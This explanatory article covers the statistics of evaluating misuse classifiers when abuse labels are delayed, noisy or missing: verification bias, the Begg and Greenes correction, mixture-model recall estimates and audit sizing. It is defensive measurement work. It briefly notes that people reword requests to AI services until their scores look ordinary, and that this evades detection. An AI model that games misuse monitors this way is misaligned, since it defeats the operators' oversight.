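# Evaluating misuse classifiers when abuse labels are delayed, noisy or incomplete

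## What is a misuse classifier, and which of its mistakes can be seen?

A misuse classifier is a system that scores content, accounts or exchanges for abuse and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. Banks use these classifiers to find fraud in card payments, mail providers to find spam, social networks to find fake accounts and threatening posts, and AI companies to find requests for dangerous help in conversations with their models. After a flag, the operator may block the payment, queue the post for human review, or only keep a record.

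Evaluating the classifier means comparing its flags with the true labels, which the operator seldom has. Staff review much of what the classifier flags but very little else, so they find innocent cases flagged by mistake fairly often. Abuse that the classifier missed mostly goes unnoticed unless a victim, a bank or the police report it.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The classifier outputs a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent cases. Operators often choose the threshold based on how many flags their staff can review, rather than by weighing those two effects. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which deals with monitors for AI agents, review capacity determines the threshold, rather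 than a target for how many flags should be correct.

Take an invented AI service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are abusive. (All figures for this service are illustrative.) Its classifier flags 2,000 exchanges, and 600 of those are abusive. Every exchange then falls into one of four cells:

| | Abusive | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 true positives | 1,400 false positives | 2,000 |
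| Not flagged | 400 false negatives | 997,600 true negatives | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The bottom-left cell of errors, the 400 false negatives, lies in the unflagged pool, meaning all the cases that the classifier let through. Four ratios summarise the table:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are abusive: 600 / 2,000 = 30%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of abusive cases that the classifier flags: 600 / 1,000 = 60%.
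- **The false-positive rate** is the share of benign cases that the classifier flags: 1,400 / 999,000, or about 0.14%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases in a stated pool that are abusive: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

Prevalence depends on the pool. It is 0.1% across the whole service but only about 0.04% in the unflagged pool, or roughly one abusive exchange in 2,500. Real figures can be lower still. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that about 0.01% of views on Snapchat, its messaging app, were of content that broke the rules.

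Although the false-positive rate is only 0.14%, 70% of the flags are wrong, because benign exchanges outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, even a small error rate on benign exchanges can produce more false flags than correct ones. Precision can also change when the classifier gets no better or worse. If abuse fell to a tenth of its level, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, the system would flag about 60 abusive exchanges and 1,400 benign ones, and precision would drop from 30% to about 4%.

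Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the example correctly classifies 600 misuse exchanges and 997,600 benign ones, which makes it 99.82% accurate. A classifier that flags nothing gets every benign exchange right and scores 99.9%, so it ranks higher on accuracy even though it catches no misuse.

### Where the labels come from

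All these ratios require someone to have sorted the cases into abusive and benign. A reference label is the judgement an evaluator treats as true for this purpose, whether or not it is correct. Operators get reference labels from half a dozen sources, each covering a different part of the table.

Many of the labels that operators rely on come from human reviewers. Reviewers mostly read flagged cases because abuse is rare. In the example, a reviewer reading exchanges at random would get through about 1,000 of them for each abusive one. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a five-month live trial in which investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from an old set of rules and 173 from a new model. They found real abuse in 3.7% of the rules' alerts and 13.3% of the model's. The model's precision was clearly higher, but the trial measured only precision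 and the number of alerts. Investigators who review only alerts cannot tell how much abuse triggered none.

Review can also be slow. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long after the first fraud a card was blocked in a working payment system. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day; most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Reviewers' standards also change. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that altered how staff labelled the samples.

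User reports are valuable because they can reveal misuse in the unflagged pool, but they cover only what somebody saw and reported. Few people report what they see. The Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* charts figures from the *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 12% of children aged 11 to 17 who met harmful content used the platform's reporting tools, while 47% ignored it or scrolled past. When the offender is the only witness, as when someone asks an AI model for help with a crime, there may be no one to report it.

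Reports are also noisy. Snapchat users filed 22.1 million of them in the second half of 2025, which led to 6.9 million enforcement actions, or 31 for every 100 reports. The rate was far lower for false information, where 795,267 reports led to 5,202 actions. Several people may report the same post, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how often a report is right. Snap gives a median time of about one minute from report to action, but a post may have been up for weeks before anyone reported it.

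Only users whom the operator has penalised can appeal, so appeals can reveal false positives but not missed cases. In the same half-year, Snapchat users lodged 471,892 appeals against locked accounts and Snap reinstated 31,951, about 7%, with a typical wait of less than a day. The share reinstated was 16% for accounts locked over weapons and under 2% for those locked over harassment. These shares are not error rates for the locks, because some wrongly locked users surely never appeal and some rightly locked users do.

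The classic label for payments is the chargeback, in which the card's issuing bank returns the money for a disputed charge. Chargebacks are useful because they can label payments that the classifier let through, but a blocked payment never produces one. They arrive late because, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains, the cardholder must first notice the charge and then dispute it. Under *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, from the CFPB, the US federal regulator of consumer finance, a cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to notify the card issuer. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, so the outcome can come five months after the statement.

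A chargeback can also be wrong. Visa (2023) tells merchants that a customer may mistake a genuine purchase for fraud because the shop's name on the bill is unclear. Other customers deny purchases they authorised. This is known as friendly fraud, and Visa's *Chargebacks* describes it as a growing share of the problem for merchants.

Investigations by police or other outside bodies tend to give strong evidence about few cases. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) comes from the fraud team at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia. It reports that the findings of such investigations are delayed by weeks to months, and that investigators have the resources to cover only some cases. A name on a police list is good evidence of fraud, but a person's absence from the list is hardly evidence of innocence.

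The newest source of labels is the model judge, an AI model that reads and labels cases. It is fast and cheap enough to read unflagged cases in bulk, and Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI tools in measuring prevalence. Both judges and the people who check them make mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers did a blind second review of 74 responses that a human had labelled as successful jailbreaks (cases where a prompt got a model past its safety rules) but the judge had not. They agreed with the human on 58 and with the judge on 16. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they would have missed any error that the judge and the human shared.

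### Why abuse is hard to label

Misuse is harder to label than photographs of birds, which experts can identify and which don't change from year to year to avoid recognition, because offenders try to hide what they are doing. A fraudster tries to make purchases on a stolen card look like the owner's, and the better the disguise, the more likely it is to fool the reviewer as well as the classifier. The cases that are hardest to detect therefore also have the worst labels.

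Abusers also change tactics, so even carefully labelled cases go out of date. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its label the "blind period", and notes that fraudsters exploit it by adapting their methods while still matching the statistical profile of honest customers. By the time the labels for one scheme arrive, the fraudsters may have moved on to another.

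It can also be unclear whether a message is abusive. "I know where you live" is a threat in one conversation and a joke in another, and the reviewer may see only that line. Even when people agree that something is abusive, they can disagree about the category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of how to sort AI security incidents, gives the example of a deepfake that gets past a content filter. It could be classed as filter bypass, misinformation or weaponised abuse, and a person might reasonably choose a different category from the classifier. This matters for any operator that measures recall separately for each policy. Some operators record the doubt in label tiers, which are levels of confidence such as confirmed, probable, unclear or benign.

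### Absent, late and wrong labels

The system logs its own decisions, so the operator always knows which row of the table a case belongs to, but may not know which column. A label can fail in three ways, and each distorts the table differently.

An unlabeled exchange can be assigned to a row of the table, flagged or unflagged, but not to a column, abusive or benign. Suppose the operator in the example reviews all 2,000 flagged exchanges correctly and reviews nothing else. It can fill in the top row and compute precision, which is 30%, but it knows only the total for the bottom row, 998,000. Recall would be 94% if 40 of those unflagged exchanges were abusive and 13% if 4,000 were, and the operator's records would be the same in both cases.

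A late label distorts the evaluation when the evaluator treats "no complaint so far" as "benign", because the case is in the wrong column until the label arrives. If 200 of the 600 abusive flags are still unconfirmed, the evaluator counts them as false positives, and measured precision is 20% instead of 30%. In the bottom row, the error favours the classifier, because a missed case that nobody has complained about yet counts as a true negative and recall looks better than it is.

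A wrong label also puts the case in the wrong column, but the case stays there because no further label is expected. If reviewers mistakenly clear 60 of the 600 abusive flags, measured precision stays at 27% however long the evaluator waits.

In practice the three can be hard to tell apart. He and Loh tested a fraud detector on an attack in which a gang loaded stolen credit cards onto Grab accounts. On one day the detector flagged 466 users, of whom 81 were on the police list of known fraudsters. Counting only those 81 as correct gives a precision of 17%. About 15 months later, they checked a random sample of 20 of the other 385 users. All 20 accounts had been deactivated, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate that precision was at least 87%.

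The correction is large and its direction is convincing, but the exact figure is less certain. Many of the bans came under later fraud cases, so some accounts may have been banned for what they did after the flag. The police list also stopped updating partway through the attack, so some of those users were never going to get a police label, although He and Loh present the episode as one of delay.

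### Three patterns of missing labels

How much missing labels harm an evaluation depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data, which *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) applies to the labels used to test a classifier. Below, Y is the true label, X is everything the operator has recorded about a case, including its score, and M = 1 if the label is missing.

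Labels are **missing completely at random** if every case has the same chance of missing its label: P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1). A disk failure that wipes out a random tenth of the review records would have this effect. The evaluator loses some data, but the remaining cases are still representative of the full set.

Labels are **missing at random** if the chance that a label is missing depends on what the operator has recorded but, given that, not on the label itself: P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1 | X). If the AI service reviews every flagged exchange and a random one in a hundred of the rest, high-scoring exchanges are far more likely to have labels, so a raw tally of the reviewed cases would be misleading. But among exchanges with the same score, the reviewed ones are typical of the others, so the evaluator can correct for the uneven coverage. This works only if every range of scores has some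 labels. An operator that reviews only flagged exchanges also meets the formal definition, but it has no information about the 998,000 unflagged ones. Reviewing only flagged exchanges is the simplest case of verification bias, the error that arises when the classifier's output affects which cases get a reference label.

Labels are **missing not at random** if whether a label is missing depends on its unseen value, even after allowing for everything observed. Chargeback labels are an example. Suppose two payments have the same amount, shop, device and score, but the cardholder made one and a thief made the other. The theft may well lead to a dispute, and so to a label, while the honest purchase almost never does. If the cardholder overlooks the theft, it also goes undisputed, and no recorded detail distinguishes it from the honest purchase.

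The same distinction determines how much a delay matters, because a late label is missing until it arrives. If neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label, the estimate from the available labels describes the classifier as it was some time ago. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls such an estimate "only lagged". If the labels the evaluator sees do depend on the model's decision or on the label itself, the estimate is also biased. The payment system that Nguyen and colleagues studied had this kind of dependence, because the wait for verification varied with the alert's risk level.

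Dervovic and Cashmore note that it is difficult to work out which pattern applies without access to the process that generated the data. An operator that chooses cases for review at random has that access, because it set the selection probabilities itself. It does not know why one cardholder called the bank and another did not.

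## What goes wrong when only flagged cases are checked?

Medical researchers have studied verification bias for decades, because a cheap test often determines who gets an expensive or painful one. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors measure the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and recommend a biopsy only if the level is above some threshold. The biopsy is more accurate, so researchers would like to use it to find out how many cancers the blood test misses. But those cancers are in men with low PSA levels, few of whom have a biopsy.

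Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented screening programme of 500 patients to show how checking mostly flagged cases can inflate sensitivity. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 agree to a biopsy and 50 have cancer. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers came from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so all 400 probably include about 50 cancers. By the same reasoning, the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably include about 67. That makes the sensitivity 67/117, or 57%.

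The invented AI service has the same problem. Its reviewers read all 2,000 flagged exchanges and find the 600 abusive ones. If users report 200 unflagged exchanges and 50 of those are abusive, the operator knows of 650 abusive exchanges. The classifier flagged 600 of them, so the operator measures recall as 600/650, or 92%, when true recall is 60%. Measured recall rises when users report fewer misses, so the operator could raise it by hiding the report button, without improving the classifier.

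The same labels give a false-positive rate of 90%, when the true rate is 0.14%. Reviewers have confirmed 1,550 exchanges as benign, and 1,400 of those were reviewed because the classifier flagged them. The other 150 came from mistaken user reports. The 90% is obviously wrong, but the 92% recall comes from the same skewed sample and looks plausible.

Measured precision is correct in this example only because reviewers read every flag. If they had time for only the 500 highest-scoring flags, and 250 of those were abusive, they would measure precision as 50% instead of 30%.

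A related error arises when flagged and unflagged cases get different reference tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later sign of a clot. Giving the better test to the positive cases tends to make both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears) look too high. Operators make a similar error when they investigate flagged cases but treat the absence of reports about the rest as proof that they are benign.

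The classifier can even influence what reviewers look for. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines research on how well police officers can tell whether someone has taken drugs. In two of the three studies, the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' examination, and they tested for certain drugs only when an officer had predicted them. A reviewer who checks a "fraud" flag only against the fraud policy makes a similar mistake, and may miss that the exchange breaks another rule the classifier overlooked.

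### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that medical researchers still use. It requires reviewing some unflagged cases. The evaluator estimates the abuse rate separately for flagged and unflagged traffic, then weights each rate by that group's share of all traffic.

Let F = 1 if the classifier flagged an exchange, Y = 1 if the exchange is abusive, and V = 1 if somebody has reviewed it. Recall is P(F = 1 | Y = 1), and by Bayes' theorem it equals A / (A + B), where

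- A = P(F = 1) × P(Y = 1 | F = 1), the share of all traffic that is flagged and abusive;
- B = P(F = 0) × P(Y = 1 | F = 0), the share that is unflagged and abusive.

The evaluator can get P(F = 1) and P(F = 0) from the operator's logs. The abuse rates among all flagged and all unflagged cases are unknown, so the evaluator substitutes the rates among the reviewed cases in each group, P(Y = 1 | F = 1, V = 1) and P(Y = 1 | F = 0, V = 1).

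Suppose the operator reviews every flag and also a random 1% of the unflagged pool, which is 9,980 exchanges. On average that sample contains 4 abusive exchanges, a rate of about 0.04%. Then A is 0.2% × 30% = 0.06% of traffic, B is 99.8% × 0.04% = 0.04%, and recall is 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. If the evaluator pooled all the reviewed cases without weighting each group by its share of traffic, recall would seem to be 600/604, or 99%, even though the 1% sample was random.

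Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, use the same weighting to monitor Yahoo Mail's classifiers, which sort emails into categories such as travel and invoices. They draw one random sample from the emails a classifier put in a category and another from the rest. They do this because human labeling is expensive and a single random sample of all mail would contain few emails from a rare category.

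The corrected recall estimate can still be far off by chance, since finding 5 abusive exchanges instead of 4 would lower it from 60% to 55%.

### How user reports break the correction

The correction assumes that labels are missing at random given the flag, which means that within the flagged and unflagged groups, a case's chance of being reviewed does not depend on whether it is abusive. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases ensures this for the unflagged group.

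User reports are not representative of unflagged exchanges, because people report exchanges that look abusive to them. In the example, 50 of the 200 reported exchanges are abusive, a rate of 25%. An evaluator who applied that rate to all 998,000 unflagged exchanges would estimate 249,500 missed cases and a recall of about 0.2%. Counting only the 50 abusive reported exchanges as missed would instead give a recall of 92%.

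The reports are still useful if the evaluator treats them as a separate group. Reviewers read all 200 reported exchanges, find the 50 abusive ones, and count them without scaling up. They then read a random 1% of the 997,800 unreported exchanges, which contain the other 350 missed cases, and multiply the number of abusive exchanges they find by 100. The two counts add up to 400 on average, which is the true number of missed cases.

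Evaluators can divide the traffic further if other recorded facts affect which cases get reviewed. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, includes the imaging and clinical information that led doctors to order the definitive test. An operator whose reviewers check new accounts more often could estimate separate abuse rates for new and old accounts. This won't help if a reviewer opened a case on a hunch that nobody recorded.

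The correction also fails if a group has hardly any reviews. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extends it to a trial in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy. He represented the group poorly, since he was biopsied because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The basic formula would also apply his result to the other 220, so either all of them would count as having cancer or none would. The corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones, but one biopsy is weak evidence about 221 men. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to give the reference test to a random share of the people who screen negative.

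### Estimating recall without looking below the threshold

Some operators review nothing below the threshold. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (Miller, Vila and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for this situation, developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre.

The framework estimates recall and the derivative of precision with respect to recall, which is how much precision changes for each point of recall gained as the operator moves the threshold to catch more abuse. Suppose the AI service lowers its threshold and gets 1,000 more flags, of which 100 are abusive. Recall rises from 60% to 70%, while precision falls from 30% (600 of 2,000 flags) to about 23% (700 of 3,000). Precision drops by about two-thirds of a point for each point of recall gained. An operator could use that figure when deciding whether to hire more reviewers.

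To estimate recall from labels above the threshold, the evaluator has to assume something about the scores below it. Miller and colleagues fit Gaussian mixture models, which treat the scores as coming from overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version there is one curve for abusive cases and one for benign cases:

f(s) = p × f₁(s) + (1 − p) × f₀(s)

Here f(s) is the density of all scores at s, p is the prevalence, and f₁ and f₀ are the bell curves for abusive and benign cases. Recall is the share of the area under the abusive curve that lies above the threshold. The labelled cases show the high-scoring end of each curve, the unlabelled scores show the combined shape of both, and the evaluator estimates the rest from the fitted model.

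In their simulations, labelling outliers, the cases with extreme scores, gave better estimates than labelling cases at random. It often did as well as an adaptive method designed to pick the best cases to label. This makes sense when abuse is rare, because a randomly chosen case is nearly always benign, so labelling it adds little information about the abusive curve. They also applied the framework to real anomaly-detection data, and the results supported the approach.

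This method's weakness is that it assumes the shape of the curve. Suppose that 200 of the 400 missed exchanges come from people who reworded their requests until the scores looked ordinary. These exchanges would form a second hump far below the threshold, where there are no labels. The hump would be hard to detect because 200 exchanges among 998,000 are too few to change the overall shape of the scores. A model that fitted everything else perfectly but missed the hump would estimate recall at 600/800, or 75%, when the true figure is 600/1,000, or 60%. The assumption is riskier for misuse than for machine faults because people who try to evade a classifier can easily produce such a hump.

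In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of mixture-model estimate on classifiers for rare categories of images. They compared it with labelling only the highest-scoring images, using each method to estimate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With few labels, the estimates based only on the top images were consistently too high because they overlooked the images that the classifier had missed. The mixture model's estimates were consistently too low. On a set of 50,000 images, both methods became accurate after several hundred labels, but by then the researchers had labelled most of the images that belonged to each category, which numbered about 50. An operator that never checks cases below its threshold cannot reach accurate estimates this way, because it never labels the abuse that its classifier missed.

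Scores from several classifiers may make the mixture easier to fit. *Evaluating multiple models* (2025) combines these scores with a small set of labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. In tests that included content moderation, this reduced estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled cases alone. Misuse disguised well enough to get low scores from all the classifiers would presumably still go unnoticed.

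### Judging a new classifier on the old one's labels

When an operator develops a new classifier, the labels it has for testing mostly come from reviews of the old one's flags. Suppose the AI service tries out a new classifier on the same 1,000,000 exchanges. It also flags 2,000, but 700 of them are abusive, compared with the old classifier's 600. The two share 1,000 flags:

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Abusive | Labelled so far? |
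|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000 | 450 | Yes |
| Old only | 1,000 | 150 | Yes |
| New only | 1,000 | 250 | No |
| Neither | 997,000 | 150 | No |

The new classifier is better on both measures, with 35% precision against 30% and 70% recall against 60%. But if the evaluator counts unlabelled cases as benign, only 450 of the new classifier's flags count as correct, and its precision appears to be 22.5%. Its recall appears to be 75% (450/600), while the old classifier's appears to be 100% because all the known abuse came from its flags, so the evaluator would keep the worse classifier.

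When the new classifier flags abusive exchanges that the old one missed, these labels count those cases as false positives, even though they are the ones that would justify replacing the old classifier. A perfect classifier, which flagged all 1,000 abusive exchanges and nothing else, would have a measured precision of only 60%.

Medical records can contain the same error. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that some definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture, so patients who never had the test count as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, that group will look healthier than it is. Similarly, if an operator's reviewers rarely read exchanges in Portuguese, a new classifier that is good at finding abuse in Portuguese will seem to raise many false alarms.

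Search-engine researchers have a similar problem. They often pool the top results from several engines, have people judge only those, and count everything outside the pool as irrelevant. An engine that did not contribute to the pool can be marked down for finding a relevant page that nobody has judged.

Leaving out the unlabelled cases makes the new classifier's precision look too high. It would be 45%, from 450 abusive cases among 1,000 labelled flags. This is an overestimate because flags that both classifiers raise are more likely to be right than flags that only one raises. Dervovic and Cashmore warn that ignoring missing labels and filling them in can both bias the estimate, unless the labels are missing completely at random.

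Measures that cover all thresholds can also be biased in either direction. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated classifiers and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. One classifier had an AUC of 0.83 on a random sample. When Cook tested it only on the half of cases it scored highest, the AUC fell to 0.72 because the easy negatives were gone. Selecting cases by an unrelated but accurate score raised the AUC to 0.94. Selecting them partly by the classifier's own score and partly by other good information gave an AUC of 0.68. Half of the simulated cases were positive, so the errors may differ in size when abuse is rare. But an evaluator who does not know how the labelled cases were chosen cannot assume that the AUC is too low or too high.

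Randomly re-checking labels can help. *SIRF* (2026) tested its risky-content detection model on 1,000 cases from a live system. The labels came from that system's outcomes, with a random human re-check. Without the re-check, the new model could never get credit for being right where the live system was wrong.

### Comparing recall without knowing how much abuse there is

To compare the two classifiers fairly, the operator needs labels for the cases where they disagree. It already has labels for everything the old classifier flagged, so reviewers only have to read the 1,000 exchanges that only the new one flagged. They find that 250 of them are abusive, which brings the new classifier's total to 700 abusive exchanges.

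If T is the unknown total number of abusive exchanges, the new classifier's recall is 700/T and the old one's is 600/T. Dividing one by the other cancels T:

(700 / T) / (600 / T) = 700 / 600 ≈ 1.17

So the new classifier catches about 17% more abuse than the old one, and the operator can work this out without reading any of the 997,000 exchanges that neither flagged. The comparison requires both classifiers to have scored the same traffic, and it could be wrong if blocking the exchanges the old classifier flagged changed what users did next.

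Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, applies the same reasoning to an invented study of 82 patients who had both CT and MRI scans for lung cancer. Doctors took biopsies from the 61 patients with at least one positive scan and from none of the other 21. CT found 26 of the confirmed cancers and MRI found 23. Neither scan's sensitivity can be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 21 patients without biopsies had cancer. But the ratio of the two sensitivities is 26/23, or about 1.13.

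The operator cannot tell from the ratio whether either classifier is good. Together the two classifiers found 850 abusive exchanges (450 + 150 + 250). If that were all the abuse, the old classifier's recall would be 71% and the new one's 82%. If there were 85,000 abusive exchanges, the recalls would be 0.7% and 0.8%, and the ratio would still be 1.17. The extra reviews do show that the old classifier's recall is at most 600/850, or 71%, so the earlier figure of 92% was too high.

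That upper limit is close to the true sensitivity only if very few of the positives are among the cases that no test flagged. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a trial with three screening tests, in which only patients who were positive on at least one test had the reference examination. The researchers calculated ratios, but they also reported absolute sensitivities, reasoning that a patient who was negative on all three tests had almost no chance of disease. That assumption may be reasonable for three tests that detect different signs of a disease. It is much less plausible for two misuse classifiers, especially if the developers trained the new one on the old one's labels, because both are then likely to miss the same kinds of abuse.

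Operators can avoid some of this trouble by choosing cases for review at random, with known probabilities, so that they can reuse the labels to evaluate later classifiers. Poms and colleagues tried this with three image classifiers. They drew a set of images for each classifier, favouring the most informative ones, then used each set to evaluate the other two classifiers. The mean squared error was at most about twice that of a set drawn for the classifier being evaluated. An archive of reviewed flags cannot be reused this way on its own, because exchanges that the old classifier let through had no chance of being included.

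## How many reviews does it take to estimate the abuse that was missed?

The likely error in a random audit's recall estimate depends mainly on how many abusive cases the reviewers find. When abuse is rare, even a large audit may find only a handful. The calculations below assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so chance is the only source of error.

### Simple random audits

If the AI service's staff review 10,000 random unflagged exchanges, they should find about 4 abusive ones and correctly estimate recall at 60%. But they could easily find 2 or 7. For a count of 4, the exact 95% interval runs from about 109 to 1,022 missed abusive exchanges, so recall could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. The interval leaves out only the abuse rates that would make a count of 4 surprisingly high or low.

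If the staff find no abuse, they can use the rule of three. When a share p of the pool is abusive, the chance that n random reviews find no abuse is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 clean reviews, the abuse rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 300 abusive exchanges and its recall would be 67%, although the audit's estimate would be 100%.

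A smaller audit is more likely to find no abuse. With 1,000 reviews, the staff would find none about two times in three, and would again estimate recall at 100%. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this gives people who evaluate their own system a perverse incentive to take small samples. Reporting an interval removes much of the incentive, because a small audit produces a wide one. If the staff found no abuse in 1,000 reviews, the rule of three would put the upper limit at almost 3,000 missed exchanges and the lower limit on recall at 17%.

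Webber studied the same problem in searches for relevant documents in lawsuits. In one example, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. If evaluators check 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 not retrieved, their recall estimates average 31%. This average is too high because underestimating the number of missed relevant documents raises the recall estimate more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. In the AI service's audit of 10,000, this bias is about two percentage points, much less than the random error.

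The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for such lopsided estimates. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Webber recommends simulation instead. The evaluator starts with a weak prior assumption about the number of relevant documents in each group, updates it with the audit's counts, and draws thousands of plausible totals for both groups. Each pair of totals gives a recall figure, and the middle 95% of those figures are the interval. For an audit that found 4 abusive exchanges, this method gives a recall interval of about 39% to 82%, slightly narrower than the exact interval.

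Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows as abuse gets rarer. For a random sample of all traffic, the number of reviews needed is about

n = R(1 − R) / (w² × prevalence)

where R is recall and w is the standard error the evaluator will accept. With a recall of 60%, a prevalence of 0.1% and a standard error of five points, that comes to 96,000 reviews. Only about 96 of them would be of abusive exchanges, and those are the only ones that carry information about recall. An operator that has already reviewed all its flags can sample only the unflagged pool, which brings the number down to about 57,000.

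If the operator has not reviewed its flags, it must also decide how to split its reviews between flagged and unflagged cases. Shang and colleagues show that the recall estimate is most precise when the ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews is √(Ω₁⁻¹ × Ω₀), where Ω₁ and Ω₀ are the odds of abuse in the flagged and unflagged groups. For the AI service, that means using only about 300 of 10,000 reviews on flags. The formula relies on a normal approximation that needs at least 5 or 10 cases in every cell of the table, so an audit that finds 4 missed exchanges has too few.

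### Dividing the unflagged pool by score

The classifier's scores can make an audit more efficient, because missed abuse is usually more common just below the threshold than far below it. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h cases, and reviewers read n_h of them and find r_h abusive, the estimated number of missed cases is

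M = Σ N_h × r_h / n_h

This is right on average however the evaluator divides the reviews, as long as every stratum gets some. The division affects the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

Var(M) = Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

Here p_h is the true abuse rate in the stratum. (The formula leaves out a small correction for reviewing a sizeable share of a stratum.) For a total of n reviews, the variance is lowest when

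n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k, with σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

So a stratum should get more reviews if it is large or if its cases are hard to predict. A stratum where nearly all cases are benign, or nearly all are abusive, needs few reviews for its size.

Suppose that 18,000 of the AI service's unflagged exchanges have fairly high scores and 320 of them are abusive. The other 980,000 have low scores and contain the remaining 80. The table compares four ways of dividing 10,000 reviews:

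| Division of reviews | High-scoring reviews | Low-scoring reviews | Expected finds, high + low | Standard error of missed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 180 | 9,820 | 3.2 + 0.8 | 198 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 89 + 0.4 | 130 |
| Optimal | 2,118 | 7,882 | 38 + 0.6 | 112 |
| In proportion to abuse | 8,000 | 2,000 | 142 + 0.2 | 200 |

A simple random audit has a standard error of about 200 missed exchanges, or 12 points of recall. Stratifying hardly helps if the evaluator samples both strata at the same rate. Dividing the reviews optimally between the strata cuts the standard error to 112 exchanges, or about 7 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 18,000 reviews with the optimal division, compared with 57,000 for a simple random audit.

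In the last row, the evaluator sends 80% of the reviews to the stratum that holds 80% of the missed abuse. Reviewers find about 142 abusive exchanges, far more than under any other division, but the estimate is no better than one from a simple random audit. They learn a lot about the high-scoring stratum but very little about the other 980,000 exchanges. The number of abusive exchanges found is therefore a poor measure of an audit's quality.

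Even under the optimal division, the low-scoring stratum accounts for almost 80% of the variance. Reviewers should find 0.6 abusive exchanges there on average, so they will usually find none or one. Finding one adds 124 exchanges to the estimate of missed abuse and lowers the recall estimate from about 65% to 57%.

More than half the time, reviewers will find no abuse in the low-scoring stratum, and the textbook interval is then misleading. When the observed rate of zero replaces p_h, the variance formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, as if it were certain to contain no abuse. The calculated standard error is about 52 when it should be 112. By the rule of three, the stratum could still hold more than 370 abusive exchanges.

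*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem in measuring how much of YouTube's content breaks its rules. In a small example with 1,000 reviews, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when reviewers found nothing in the low-risk group. In a larger simulation with five strata, textbook intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. A stratified version of the Wilson interval worked better and was slightly conservative. It in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each stratum so that no estimated rate is exactly zero.

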